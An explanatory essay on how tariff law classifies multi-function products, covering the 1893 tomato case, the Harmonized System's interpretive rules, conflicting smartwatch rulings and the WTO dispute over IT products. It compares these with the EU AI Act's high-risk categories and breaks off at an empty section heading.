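# Multi-function products in tariff law and the high-risk categories of AI law

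## Why do new products fall between legal categories?

Many laws sort products into categories and attach different obligations to each. In customs law, the rate an importer pays depends on which tariff entry describes the goods. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, puts heavier obligations on artificial intelligence in some uses than in others. Legislators write the categories with familiar products in mind, but manufacturers keep inventing new products, some of which fit more than one category because they do more than one thing. Someone has to decide which category these multi-function products belong in. Customs officials have made such decisions for well over a century, so most of the evidence about them comes from tariffs.

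A law of this type needs a list, a test and a difference in treatment. The list is closed, so the officials who apply it cannot add an entry for a product that is hard to classify. The test decides whether a product belongs in a category by what it is made of, what it does or what its maker intends it for. The legal burden then changes abruptly at the boundary between categories. Grainger (2024), in *Customs Tariff Classification and the Use of Assistive Technologies*, gives the example of coffee: the EU charges no import duty on unroasted beans and 7.5 percent on roasted ones. An importer with €100,000 worth of beans therefore owes either nothing or €7,500, and the duty is the same for a light roast as for a dark one. Where neighboring entries carry the same rate, few people have reason to argue about which applies.

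### A tomato at the port of New York

In the spring of 1886, John Nix and three other importers brought tomatoes from the West Indies into New York. The Tariff Act of 1883 put a 10 percent duty on vegetables "in their natural state" and let fruit in free. Edward Hedden, the collector of the port, charged the duty. The importers paid under protest and sued him in February 1887 to recover the money. Justice Horace Gray recorded these facts in the US Supreme Court's opinion, which *Cabinet* magazine reprinted in 2006 as *It's a Vegetable, Goddamn It!* The Act's entries for vegetables and fruit did not mention tomatoes, but used general words to cover any vegetables or fruit not named elsewhere in the Act.

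The only evidence at trial was dictionary definitions and the testimony of two men with thirty years in the produce business. The importers' lawyer read out definitions of "fruit" and "vegetables" and asked the two men whether the words had any special meaning in trade. One said that the trade used "fruit" only for plants or parts of plants that contain the seeds. The other knew of no special meaning. The lawyer then read the entry for "tomato" from each dictionary. The collector's side read the entries for pea, eggplant, cucumber, squash and pepper, and the importers then read those for potato, turnip, parsnip, cauliflower, cabbage, carrot and bean. The trial court directed a verdict for the collector, and the Supreme Court affirmed it on May 10, 1893, seven years after the tomatoes had arrived.

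In *Nix v. Hedden*, Gray first looked for a special meaning in commerce and found no evidence of one, though another judge might have made more of the first witness's remark about seeds. So he gave the words their ordinary meaning, which judges know as speakers of the language; dictionaries were only "aids to the memory." He granted that tomatoes are botanically the fruit of a vine, as are cucumbers, squashes, beans and peas. But buyers and sellers of food call all of these vegetables, and people grow them in kitchen gardens and eat them with the main part of dinner, not generally as dessert. He also cited an earlier case in which the Court had declined to class beans as seeds because people mostly use them as a vegetable.

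The tomato fitted the descriptions of both a fruit and a vegetable, so the Court had to choose between the botanical and culinary meanings of those words. Botanists sort plants by structure, while cooks sort them by their place in a meal. The culinary meaning suits a schedule that Congress had headed "Provisions." But the Court did not explain why Congress taxed vegetables and not fruit, so we can't tell from its opinion whether taxing tomatoes served the purpose of the tax.

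### The Harmonized System

The 1883 tariff was one country's list, written in words. Nearly all countries now start from a common numbered list, the Harmonized System (HS). The World Customs Organization, an intergovernmental body, maintains it. According to its *What is the Harmonized System (HS)?*, more than 200 countries and economies base their tariffs on the HS, which covers over 98 percent of the merchandise in international trade.

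The list has 21 sections divided into numbered chapters, and the first two digits of a code give the chapter. The first four digits give the heading, such as 0902 for tea, and the first six give the subheading, such as 0902.10 for unfermented green tea in packages of up to three kilograms. Countries add further digits for their own purposes. Grainger notes that the EU uses them to charge no duty on tires for civil aircraft and 4.5 percent on other aircraft tires. The edition due in 2028 will have 1,229 headings and 5,852 subheadings, according to the World Customs Organization's *HS 2028 Amendments* (2026).

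Each product has only one correct code. Officials choose between rival headings by applying six General Rules of Interpretation in order. Entries labeled "Other" cover whatever the specific entries miss, so every product has a code, though sometimes an uninformative one. Finding the correct code is hard in practice. Grainger cites an estimate by Canada's Auditor General that 20 percent of the goods entering the country in fiscal year 2015–16 were misclassified. Some were presumably misclassified through carelessness or evasion rather than real doubt about the rules.

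### The AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. High-risk systems are allowed but must meet the Act's strictest requirements, which cover risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight and a conformity assessment before sale. Some other systems have only transparency duties. A chatbot, for instance, must generally make clear that people are dealing with a machine. Most remaining software has few or no obligations under the Act.

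A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which names specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts together with democratic processes. The list includes software for ranking job applicants but not software for ranking restaurants. Article 6 sets the tests for whether a system falls under the list, and they depend heavily on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends for it. The provider is the party that develops the system and puts it on the market. The deployer is the party that uses it under its own authority, such as an employer.

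Annex III is easiest to apply to software with one job, but a general-purpose AI system has many. The same assistant may translate a contract and compare résumés. Such a system is built on a general-purpose AI model, a large trained network that the Act regulates separately. The model's makers must document it, publish a summary of its training content and have a copyright policy, with further duties for the models that pose the widest risks. These duties do not determine whether a system built on the model is high-risk. AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose and use tools with limited human direction, are even harder to classify, and the Act has no separate category for them.

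The HS covers every product and its codes are mutually exclusive, so each product gets exactly one code, even when two descriptions fit it. Annex III of the AI Act leaves out most software, but more than one of the Act's duties can apply to the same system. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants may be high-risk and also subject to the rule that applicants must be told they are dealing with a machine.

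### Why better drafting does not cure the problem

Congress could have settled the classification of tomatoes by naming them in the Act of 1883. But the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) that no amount of such drafting can remove the general difficulty. A rule that forbids vehicles in a public park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy automobile. Hart wrote that a general word has a core of settled meaning and around it a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Human invention keeps producing more of these cases. Someone then has to decide whether the word applies, and logic alone does not dictate the answer.

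Hart later called this the open texture of law. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, he traced it partly to language and partly to two handicaps of legislators. They cannot know every combination of features that the future will bring, and this ignorance makes their aim indeterminate. A council that bans vehicles from a park has decided that quiet is worth the loss of cars and buses, but not whether it is also worth more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because nobody thought of one. The official who encounters the toy car has to settle that question for the first time, and cannot do so from the word "vehicle" alone.

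On Hart's account, rules for interpreting rules also consist of general words, so they can reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. The same is likely true of the six interpretive rules in the HS. Hart also thought that fixed rules work well where, as with killing, one easily recognized feature matters so much that hardly any other circumstance changes the verdict. Multi-function products are often the opposite, because they have several features that each point to a different entry.

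Officials can suppress the doubt by fixing a word's meaning, picking some features of the plain case and treating them as decisive everywhere. This brings certainty, but it means settling future cases "in the dark," in the words of Hart's chapter. In the extreme version, a term has the same meaning in every rule where it appears, whatever is at stake in each. Customs codes come close to this. Governments use HS codes for sales taxes, trade sanctions and controls on drugs and chemical weapons as well as for duties, so a decision about how to classify a product can have consequences unrelated to the tariff.

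Hart's hard cases are ones where a rule's words don't settle the answer. The American legal theorist Frederick Schauer drew attention to cases where the words are clear but the result is still wrong. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), Schauer describes a rule as a generalization that stands in for an underlying reason. The reason for a minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, is that only responsible people should drive. The age limit covers too much, because it bars some responsible fifteen-year-olds, and too little, because it allows reckless adults to drive. It is a rule rather than a rule of thumb because officials follow it even in these cases, which is what Schauer means by calling a generalization entrenched. An official free to return to the underlying reason each time would be deciding case by case and using the rule only as guidance.

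Schauer noticed that making an exception to a rule seems a smaller claim of authority than extending it. A restaurant with a "no dogs" rule can easily admit a well-behaved guide dog. Using the same rule to exclude bears and pigs seems a larger step, because the author of the rule may have left them out on purpose. He added that which step is larger depends on how one compares wrongful uses of power with wrongful failures to use it. When the law uses a closed list, an official will usually need the legislature to add a product that seems dangerous, but may not need it to exempt a listed product that seems harmless.

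Lon Fuller, another American legal philosopher, doubted that even the core of a rule is independent of its purpose. Suppose, he wrote in reply to Hart, that some patriots want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. Is that a forbidden vehicle? Schauer's *Formalism* (1988) separates several claims Fuller might be making. He may have meant that a decent legal system needs a way out of absurd results, or that judges ought to read rules in light of their purpose. Both are views about how officials should treat rules, and both assume that the literal words can produce an answer officials might want to avoid. If Fuller meant instead that the words have no meaning until someone supplies the purpose, Schauer thinks he was mistaken, because the rule does exclude the truck, even if that result is silly. Schauer seems right on this point, and *Nix* supports him, since the Court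 reached a definite result without discussing the purpose of the duty. Whether the law should provide a way out of absurd results is a separate choice. The AI Act provides one through an exception to Annex III for some systems that pose little risk.

### When it pays to decide in advance

A legislature could avoid ill-fitting lists by requiring importers to pay "a fair duty" or developers to take "reasonable care," and letting officials and courts work out the rest. The American legal economist Louis Kaplow analyzed that choice in terms of cost. He calls a law a rule if the legislature supplies its content before people act, and a standard if an adjudicator supplies it afterward. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) illustrates the difference with water pollution. A rule lists the hazardous substances that nobody may release, while a standard forbids releasing hazardous substances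 and leaves it to a later proceeding to determine which ones are hazardous.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues roughly that a rule costs more to make and a standard costs more to use. Making a rule requires somebody to investigate the substances and write the list, while using a standard requires each company to predict what a court will hold and each court to work the matter out. The rule's extra cost falls once, but the standard's recurs with every case. If a rule costs F more to write and saves s in each of n cases, it is cheaper when n × s is greater than F, counting only these costs. With invented figures, a list that costs $100,000 more to write and saves $450 each time someone consults it pays for itself at the 223rd case. When people can look up a rule more cheaply than they can predict a standard, the rule has the further benefit that more of them will act as the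 law intends.

By this reasoning, tariffs are close to the ideal case for rules, because the same goods cross the same borders millions of times and it would be absurd to investigate every crate of tea afresh. When a kind of product is new, there are few cases, so n is small, and the information needed to write a good tariff entry is expensive or does not yet exist, so F is large. As sales grow, the balance shifts toward a rule. This shift does not always require new legislation. Kaplow treats a standard as already rule-like if everyone knows that adjudicators will follow, for example, a recent government study.

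Kaplow also insisted that timing and detail are separate matters. A tax code can be extremely fine-grained, while a court applying a standard has limited time and can consider only part of what is relevant. Standards therefore do not necessarily fit cases more closely than rules, though people tend to suppose they do. A misfit of the kind Schauer described may only mean that the categories are too coarse, and a legislature can split them if the improvement is worth the expense. But splitting cannot provide for products nobody has imagined, which was Hart's point. It also creates more boundaries, so a product with four functions can straddle more of them in a list of 5,852 entries than in a list of fifty.

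This argument needs caution when applied to both tariffs and AI, because Kaplow's model concerns laws that control harmful conduct. Kaplow says that the benefits of precision are different in taxation, where they concern fairness between taxpayers and the distortion of incentives. A duty on tomatoes is a tax, so a classification error costs somebody money. Annex III is meant to prevent harm, and job applicants may be left without protection if a hiring system is put in the wrong category.

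### Three kinds of misfit

A product may fit two categories, as the tomato did. An electric toothbrush is both a toothbrush and a domestic appliance with a motor, but the HS requires a single classification. Grainger reports that customs ordinarily classifies it as an appliance. Disputes under the AI Act are different because most of what a general assistant does is not on any list. The question there is whether one listed use, such as ranking job applicants, puts the whole product in the high-risk category.

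A product may also fit no specific category. Customs law then classifies it under "Other", and the importer pays whatever rate that entry carries. An AI system, by contrast, is not classed as high-risk if its use does not appear in Annex III and EU product-safety law does not cover it. Its provider then avoids the heaviest requirements, even if the system is dangerous.

Finally, a product may change category after sale. Customs law mostly avoids this problem by classifying goods as they are when they cross the border. A company that imports unroasted coffee and roasts it in Europe owes no further import duty, and the lower rate on unroasted coffee gives it a reason to do so. The category of software is less settled, because a provider can add a function with an update, and a deployer can use an assistant bought for writing letters to screen applicants. An AI agent may change category without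 an update or a new assignment from the deployer, since it can take up a task listed as high-risk in the middle of a job if that is the next step toward its goal.

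## How does customs law classify a product that does several things?

Customs officers use the six General Rules of Interpretation (GRIs) to narrow a product's possible headings in the HS to one. For some goods, including machines, legal notes replace the general rules with their own tests. Customs authorities have applied the same steps to many smartwatches and reached different headings.

The HS sorts products by many features at once, so overlaps are inevitable. The World Customs Organization (WCO)'s *Exploratory Study on a Possible Strategic Review of the Harmonized System* contrasts it with a list of dog breeds, which sorts by one feature and so has one place for each dog. In the HS, some headings describe a material, while others describe a function, an industry or a stage of processing. A wooden chair is therefore both an article of wood and a piece of furniture. The WCO calls such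 products "borderline" goods, and most of the complexity in the rules comes from dealing with them.

### The six rules

The GRIs fit on a single page. In the text printed in the Canada Border Services Agency's *Customs Tariff 2022* (2022), an officer with a product to classify takes these steps:

1. Under GRI 1, the officer reads the headings together with the legal notes to each section and chapter. If only one heading describes the product, that is the answer. The titles of chapters have no legal force.
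2. GRI 2 widens the headings. A heading for an article also covers the article in pieces, or unfinished if it already has the essential character of the finished one. A heading for a material also covers mixtures and goods made partly of that material.
3. If the product fits two or more headings, GRI 3(a) prefers the most specific description. A heading for shavers would beat a heading for hand-held electrical tools. But when each heading describes only part of a composite product, the headings count as equally specific, however detailed one of them is.
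4. Under GRI 3(b), the officer classifies a mixture, a composite product or a retail set by the material or component that gives the whole its essential character.
5. If that fails too, GRI 3(c) selects the heading that comes last in numerical order "among those which equally merit consideration."
6. GRI 4 is for a product that fits no heading. It goes in the heading for the goods it most resembles.
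7. Under GRI 6, the officer repeats the process among the subheadings of the chosen heading, comparing only subheadings at the same level.

The remaining rule, GRI 5, concerns cases and packaging, which are usually classified with their contents. For example, a fitted camera case sold with a camera falls under the camera's heading.

Officers settle the heading before they compare subheadings, so an importer can't argue for a six-digit subheading that describes the product perfectly if that subheading belongs to another heading. The legal notes have the same force as the headings, and the 2022 edition contains 480 of them, by the World Customs Organization's count. Some notes override the later rules. In the chapter on organic chemicals, a note assigns any chemical that fits two of the chapter's headings to the later one, even if the earlier one describes it better. More than half of respondents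 to the organization's survey had trouble understanding how to apply the GRIs, and nearly a quarter said they rarely used them.

### Special notes for machines

Section XVI of the HS covers machinery and electrical equipment, in Chapters 84 and 85. Machines with several functions are so common there that the section has its own test for them. Under Note 3, which appears in the Canada Border Services Agency's *Customs Tariff* (2024), a machine designed for two or more complementary or alternative functions belongs in the heading for its principal function. The same test applies to several machines fitted together to form a whole. Because the test is in a legal note, officers apply it under GRI 1, before considering essential character.

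In January 2026, HMRC, the UK's tax and customs authority, applied Note 3 to a pair of audio glasses that play music, handle phone calls, record sound and read notifications aloud. It classified them as communication apparatus (*Information for ruling 600014385*, HMRC, 2026).

Note 4 covers the reverse situation, in which several machines do one job. If the components are meant to contribute together to a clearly defined function, and a heading in Chapter 84 or 85 covers that function, the whole group belongs in that heading, even if the components are separate or joined only by pipes or cables. Pumps, pipes and nozzles that together irrigate a field would count as a single spraying appliance.

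Under Note 6(E) to Chapter 84, a machine that contains a computer, or works with one, but performs a specific function other than data processing belongs in the heading for that function, or in a residual heading if there is none. A washing machine with a powerful processor is therefore still classified as a washing machine. Many ordinary appliances now contain something like a computer as the HS defines it, which is roughly a machine that stores programs, does arithmetic, can run whatever programs its user chooses, and can alter a program's execution by logical decision while it runs.

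Note 3 does not cover products with no principal function. For machines in Chapter 84, the relevant notes are in *Nuclear reactors, boilers, machinery and mechanical appliances; parts thereof*, the Swiss Federal Office for Customs and Border Security's 2022 text of the chapter. Under Note 8, a machine with no principal purpose generally goes to heading 8479, a residual heading for machinery. Note 2 also gives most machines in headings 8401 to 8424 priority over those in headings 8425 to 8480, so the earlier heading applies, whereas under GRI 3(c) the later one does.

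These notes can't fully settle the classification of a smartwatch. Note 3 applies only to machines described in Chapters 84 and 85, and Section XVI excludes articles of Chapters 90 and 91. A smartwatch's radio belongs in heading 8517, which covers telephones and other apparatus for sending and receiving data, but pedometers are in heading 9029, other measuring instruments are in 9031 and wristwatches are in 9102. Officers have to go back to GRI 3 to choose among functions in different sections.

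### How the Apple Watch became a communication device

In December 2014, Apple asked U.S. Customs and Border Protection for an advance ruling, a binding answer given before import. The agency replied with ruling H260060, *Tariff classification of the Apple “Apple Watch” wearable electronic device*, dated July 14, 2015.

The agency applied GRI 1 first, as required. The obvious heading was 9102, which covers wristwatches. But the Apple Watch had an operating system, a microphone, a radio and motion sensors, all uncommon in watches, and its main purpose was to run apps that exchanged data with an iPhone. The agency treated the fact that people wear it on the wrist as a matter of physical shape. It concluded that the device differed too much from the articles in heading 9102 to be classified there under GRI 1.

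The agency then matched the radio to heading 8517, the sound functions to 8519, the video display to 8521, the heart rate monitor to 9029 and the motion sensors to 9031. The computer heading was not a candidate, and the wristwatch heading no longer was. GRI 2(a) did not apply because the product was neither unfinished nor unassembled. GRI 3(a) did not settle the choice, since each heading described only one part of a composite product.

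That left essential character, a term the HS does not define. The agency consulted the WCO's Explanatory Notes, an official but non-binding commentary. They suggest considering a component's nature, bulk, quantity, weight or value, or its role in the use of the goods. These factors can conflict, since the bulkiest part of a product may be the cheapest. US courts had treated the role in use as the most important factor, and so did the agency.

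The agency compared what the Apple Watch could do with and without a phone. On its own, the watch could tell the time, play stored music, track exercise, show photographs and make payments. Connected to an iPhone, it could also perform most of the functions Apple advertised, such as answering messages and giving directions. The agency decided that the radio was the indispensable component because it let the watch exchange data with the phone. The agency therefore classified the watch in heading 8517 under GRI 3(b), without needing GRI 3(c) or GRI 4. Within that heading, it chose subheading 8517.62, which covers machines that receive, convert and transmit data, and the duty was zero.

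The World Customs Organization (WCO) had already taken the same direction. Its Harmonized System Committee, in which member countries decide disputed classifications, considered smartwatches in March 2015 and put all four devices it examined in 8517.62, according to the WCO's *Clarification on the classification of smart watches, drones and various other products* (2015). One of the resulting opinions, 8517.62/23, became important in Europe nine years later.

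US tariff law treats the Apple Watch's strap as a watch strap, even though it does not treat the device itself as a watch. Apple argued that the bands were parts of a radio device, which would have made them duty-free. The law firm Steptoe reports that US customs classified them under GRI 1 in heading 9113, which covers watch straps and usually carries duties of 1.8 to 11.2 percent. The radio did not need a strap to work, and the bands held the device to the wrist like any other watch strap.

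### How a smartwatch became a wristwatch in the EU

In March 2024, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/964* set the tariff heading for a particular smartwatch, and the decision binds customs officers in every EU member state. The watch had a touch screen about 2.8 centimeters across, motion and heart rate sensors, and Bluetooth, but it could not take a SIM card or make contactless payments. Without a phone, it could show the time and date, measure heart rate and the phases of sleep, count steps and record speed.

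Connecting this watch to a phone added less than it did for the Apple Watch. The wearer could see and reject incoming calls but not answer them, and could read the first part of a text message and send a ready-made reply. The watch could also control music on the phone and track stress.

The Commission first applied GRI 3(b) to the watch and its charger, which were a retail set because they came in one box. The watch obviously gave the set its essential character. The Commission then applied the same test to the watch itself and found functions that belonged to four headings: communication apparatus (8517), pedometers (9029), measuring instruments (9031) and wristwatches (9102). It judged these functions equally important to the use of the device, so none was the principal function and no component gave the watch its essential character. GRI 3(c) therefore required the last of the four headings,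 9102.

The Commission still had to address the WCO's opinion 8517.62/23, which had put a smartwatch in heading 8517, the communication heading. It distinguished the opinion rather than rejecting it, concluding that the EU's watch was "not comparable" to the one in the opinion. Without a connected phone, the EU's watch could perform many functions that fall outside heading 8517, and these mattered as much as its communication functions.

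The Apple Watch also worked without a phone, so that cannot fully explain the difference. The US agency stressed the functions the watch lost without a phone, while the Commission stressed those it kept. GRI 3(b) does not settle which comparison an officer should make. The Commission's case seems stronger for a device that cannot answer a call or compose a full message, but the Commission only asserted that the functions were equally important. Its regulation gives no figures for what the components cost or how people use them.

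The Commission also described the principal function as the component that gives the device its essential character, which merges two separate HS tests. Principal function, in Note 3, concerns what a machine does, while essential character concerns what it is made of and can depend on a part's weight or price. The distinction probably made no difference for the Commission's watch, because the Commission found the functions equal, but it could matter for a device with one expensive component that its owner seldom uses.

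### Whether the disagreement lasted

The US and European positions remained apart, although some later rulings are weaker evidence of a conflict than they look. In *The tariff classification of Smart Watches from China* (May 29, 2025), U.S. Customs and Border Protection put two more smartwatches in subheading 8517.62 without giving a step-by-step analysis. According to the ruling, both watches needed a phone for all their functions, so the Commission's main reason for choosing heading 9102 would not apply to them, and an EU officer might well have put them in 8517 too.

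A clearer conflict appeared in Britain that December. The product in HMRC's *Information for ruling 600013667* (2025) had 16 gigabytes of memory, satellite positioning and contactless payments. When connected to a phone, it could send and receive messages and emails. It therefore had more in common with the Apple Watch than with the simple device in the EU regulation. HMRC nevertheless found no essential character, applied GRI 3(c) and classified the product as a wristwatch.

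HMRC's own rulings have also been inconsistent. In February 2024, *Information for ruling 600009954* (HMRC, 2024) placed a smartwatch with Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, satellite positioning and contactless payments in 8517.62. It cited GRI 1 for the heading, which suggests that HMRC saw no need for a tie-break rule. For another smartwatch, HMRC chose the wristwatch heading under GRI 3(b) because it found that the watch gave the product its essential character. The three rulings used three different rules to reach two headings. The February 2024 ruling runs until February 2027 and the December 2025 ruling until December 2028. Unless HMRC withdraws one of them, two watches with similar hardware can enter the UK under different headings at the same time.

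Countries may disagree partly because the WCO's opinions now support both headings, depending on the device. In its December 2025 ruling, HMRC cited a WCO opinion adopted in 2023 under subheading 9102.12, which covers electric wristwatches with only a digital display. Some of the apparent disagreement may therefore be about which opinion a given watch resembles. Importers still have to guess which one the customs officer will choose.

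### How small differences move the result

Adidas's miCoach Smart Run was a running watch with satellite positioning, a heart rate monitor, a motion sensor and a music player. It showed the time for two seconds before dimming. In June 2014, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Tariff classification of the “miCoach Smart Run” multi-function watch* (2014) put it with measuring instruments in heading 9031, at a duty of 1.7 percent, rather than in either of the two headings above.

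The agency considered five headings for the Adidas watch, including 9102 for wristwatches. It followed an appeals court's approach to weather stations with clocks and found that timekeeping was subordinate to the other functions, because those functions accounted for much of the price and Adidas marketed the watch as a training aid for serious runners. This ruled out 9102. The four remaining components were similar in bulk and value and worked together, so the agency could not say which gave the watch its essential character. It therefore applied GRI 3(c) and chose 9031, the last of the remaining headings in numerical order.

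The same rule would have led to heading 9102 if the agency had considered timekeeping as important as the other functions. The agency had reached that result for simpler products. *The tariff classification of digital watches with pedometers from China* (U.S. Customs and Border Protection, 2009), issued in March 2009, used GRI 3(c) to classify two such watches as wristwatches. The agency did the same with the Polar AW200, an activity watch, because it could find no essential character. The Commission's reasoning in 2024 was therefore close to the agency's own reasoning in these earlier cases.

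The miCoach also had Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, but the agency did not list the communication heading as a candidate. About a year later, it found that the radio gave the Apple Watch its essential character. The miCoach used its radio to send music and coaching cues to headphones and to upload exercise data, whereas most of the Apple Watch's functions depended on a phone. Similar components can therefore matter much more in one product than in another, depending on the software around them.

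Fitbit's products moved from heading 9031 to heading 8517 over a few years. The first Fitbit Tracker counted steps and passed its data to a base station attached to a computer, and in 2009 the agency placed it in 9031. Customs officials in Middleburg Heights, Ohio, chose that heading again in 2016 for a shipment of newer Fitbits. The company protested, and headquarters overruled the officials in U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Protest No. 4101-2016-100262; Tariff Classification of various Fitbit wearable fitness trackers* (2017). The newer trackers connected to a phone app, which displayed results after Fitbit's servers had processed the data. Headquarters decided that the radio gave the trackers their essential character, so they belonged in 8517 and the duty fell from 1.7 percent to zero.

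This result is hard to reconcile with why people buy fitness trackers. The ruling describes the devices as designed primarily to track health and fitness, and a buyer who wanted only to send data to a phone would have no use for one. But the agency could fairly reply that much of the tracking was useless until the data reached the app. Both descriptions are accurate, and the choice between them determined the heading.

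A product's appearance does not reliably predict its classification either. In July 2016, *Tariff classification of a quartz analog wristwatch equipped with an accelerometer* (U.S. Customs and Border Protection, 2016) classified a Timex watch with hands, a motion sensor and Bluetooth as a wristwatch. Two years later, *Tariff classification of Kronaby hybrid smartwatches* (U.S. Customs and Border Protection, 2018) placed the Kronaby models in subheading 8517.62 under GRI 3(b), although they also looked like traditional watches and had wireless technology.

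### What each tie-breaker achieves

Under GRI 3(a), a specific heading takes priority over a broader one. If the tariff's drafters gave a type of product its own heading, they presumably wanted it classified there. The rule seldom helps with multi-function products, because each heading usually describes only one of the functions, and such headings count as equally specific.

Classifying a product by its essential character ties the duty to what the product is. A device that people use mainly to communicate is charged the duty on communication devices, and adding a cheap clock to it should not change that. But the test leaves customs officials discretion. In the Apple ruling, U.S. Customs and Border Protection quoted a court's definition of essential character as what is "indispensable to the structure, core or condition of the article." A smartwatch without a screen or a battery would be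 as useless as one without a radio, so indispensability alone cannot determine which component gives the watch its essential character, and the agency also had to decide what the watch was for.

The principal function test avoids some of this difficulty because officers can compare functions without first assigning each to a physical part. But they still have to rank the functions, which can be hard. A machine that prints, scans and copies may do each about equally often, and people may buy it because it does all three.

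GRI 3(c) applies when officers cannot rank the competing headings, and it selects the one that comes last in numerical order. Once officers agree on which headings are in contention, they need no expertise to apply it, and every country gets the same answer. In Kaplow's terms, the essential character test in GRI 3(b) is a standard and numerical order is a rule. Together, GRI 3(c), GRI 4 and the residual headings guarantee that every product can be classified.

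However, GRI 3(c) does not take into account the reason for the duty. A government may tax watches to protect its watchmakers and let communication equipment in free to help its businesses, but under GRI 3(c) heading 9102 prevails over 8517 only because its number is higher. If the drafters of the HS had put watches before telephones, the Commission's reasoning would have made the smartwatch a measuring instrument under heading 9031.

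The numbering can make matters worse because chapters tend to begin with less processed goods and end with broad residual headings. The World Customs Organization warns that this arrangement can cause "very serious problems" for rules that select the last heading. For example, such a rule can put the miCoach, a running watch with a music player, in heading 9031, a poor description of the product because it covers measuring instruments not specified elsewhere in its chapter.

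GRI 3(c) gives a certain result only once it is settled which headings are being compared. The last heading wins only among those that "equally merit consideration," so an importer who dislikes the last heading will argue that it should be excluded earlier. In the miCoach case, the agency excluded the wristwatch heading before applying the rule, while the Commission kept it in. Respondents to the WCO's survey listed both "equally merit consideration" and "essential character" among the terms that gave them trouble. Some contributors to the study also worried that such vague terms make it easier to pass off fraud as an honest mistake.

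Classification can affect more than the ordinary duty. In its May 2025 ruling on two Chinese smartwatches, U.S. Customs and Border Protection applied an ordinary rate of zero, but two additional duties on Chinese goods came to 27.5 percent. At the time, a further 10 percent "reciprocal" tariff applied to goods from all countries, with exceptions for listed subheadings. The watches were exempt because their subheading, 8517.62, was on the list. A smartwatch in an unlisted subheading would have owed the tariff, even if it had been classified there only because of numerical order.

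If a product is important enough, the WCO can name it in the HS so that officers don't have to work through this analysis. The 2022 edition added a specific entry for smartphones, partly to end legal challenges based on GRI 3. It also added provisions for drones, partly because officials had struggled to decide whether a camera drone got its essential character from its ability to fly or from its camera.

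## Does a product leave its category when it gains a new function?

Smartwatches and camera drones were new kinds of product when customs officers first had to classify them, but computer monitors, television set-top boxes and printers already had places in the tariff when their makers gave them new functions. Monitors could now show films from a DVD player, set-top boxes could record programs, and printers could scan and copy. The European Union (EU) had promised in the 1990s to let computer equipment in duty-free, but by 2008 it was charging duties of up to 14 percent on many of these machines because of their new functions. The United States, Japan and Taiwan took the case to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where a panel ruled against the EU in August 2010.

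### The promise of 1996

The Information Technology Agreement (ITA) came out of a WTO conference in Singapore in December 1996. Its members agreed to abolish their duties on computers, semiconductors, telecommunications equipment and related goods, and they came to account for about 97 percent of world trade in those goods. Yang's *A Review of the WTO Dispute on the European Union Tariff Treatment* describes the agreement's two lists of products. Attachment A consists of headings and subheadings from the 1996 edition of the HS. Attachment B describes products in ordinary language, and members must admit these duty-free wherever they are classified in the HS.

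Each government wrote its promises into its WTO schedule, which sets the maximum duties it may charge on imports from other WTO members. Customs officers apply the tariff rather than the schedule, but a government that rearranges its tariff must still keep its duties within those maximums.

Before 1996, the EU charged duties of up to 14 percent on some of these goods, according to Conconi and Howse (2012) in *Panel Report on EC–IT Products*. It gave up those duties partly to provide its industries with cheaper components and partly because Finland and Sweden, which joined the EU in 1995, had strong exporters of telecommunications equipment. But it insisted on excluding most consumer electronics from the agreement, including television sets and video cameras, to protect Dutch and French television makers. Computer screens therefore became duty-free while televisions did not, at a time when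 few people would have confused the two.

By the time of the dispute, a lot of money depended on the distinction. Trade in the goods the ITA covers had grown from $1.2 trillion in 1996 to $4 trillion in 2008. The EU imported about $11 billion of the three disputed products in 2007, according to IBTimes' *EU loses in WTO information technology row*. Estimates of the duty are hard to reconcile. Conconi and Howse cite EU revenue of about €300 million a year, while officials in Taiwan thought the ruling would save exporters of flat screens alone up to $611 million a year.

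### Sockets, hard disks and copying speeds

The EU kept its promise of duty-free treatment in force but used regulations and explanatory notes to tell customs officers which features disqualified a product. The WTO panel's report, *European Communities and Its Member States* (2010), goes through these features one by one.

| Product | Feature that led to a duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Flat-panel monitor | A DVI socket (a type of digital video connection), or the ability to show pictures from a source other than a computer | 14% |
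| Set-top box with internet access | A hard disk or DVD drive for recording or playback | 13.9% |
| Set-top box with internet access | An Ethernet, Wi-Fi or ISDN connection in place of a conventional modem | 14% |
| Laser-type printer that also scans and copies | Copying at more than 12 pages a minute, or having no fax function | 6% |

A temporary measure suspended the duty on some monitors, including color LCD models of up to 22 inches with certain screen proportions. When the member states voted on flat panels in March 2005, Denmark abstained, and Ireland put on record that "converging technologies" had made classification difficult.

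In its *Opening Statement of the United States of America* (2009), the Office of the US Trade Representative said that half of all LCD monitors already had a DVI socket and that a large and growing majority of multifunction printers copied more than 12 pages a minute. American officials called the EU's criteria arbitrary and said they reversed the agreement's intended effect, because manufacturers would pay more duty as they improved their products.

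### The EU's case for renegotiating

The EU argued that its promise covered only the products its negotiators had known. It said a monitor that could also serve as a television screen was a new product, fundamentally different from the computer monitors of 1996, when no LCD screen had a DVI socket. The ITA provides for periodic meetings at which members review the list, and the EU thought members should decide there whether products with consumer functions belonged on it.

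The complainants replied that this would soon make the agreement obsolete. Susan Schwab, the US trade representative when the dispute began, said very few products would qualify if only 1996 technology counted.

Each side's position had an awkward consequence. If a product with new features lost its duty-free status until the members agreed otherwise, any one member could keep the duty in place by refusing to agree. Yang reported in 2014 that every attempt to lengthen the duty-free list had in fact failed. But if new features never mattered, a manufacturer might bring in a television duty-free by making it work with a computer, and the EU had bargained specifically to keep televisions out. The panel had to interpret the wording in a way that avoided both results.

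### Monitors that show films

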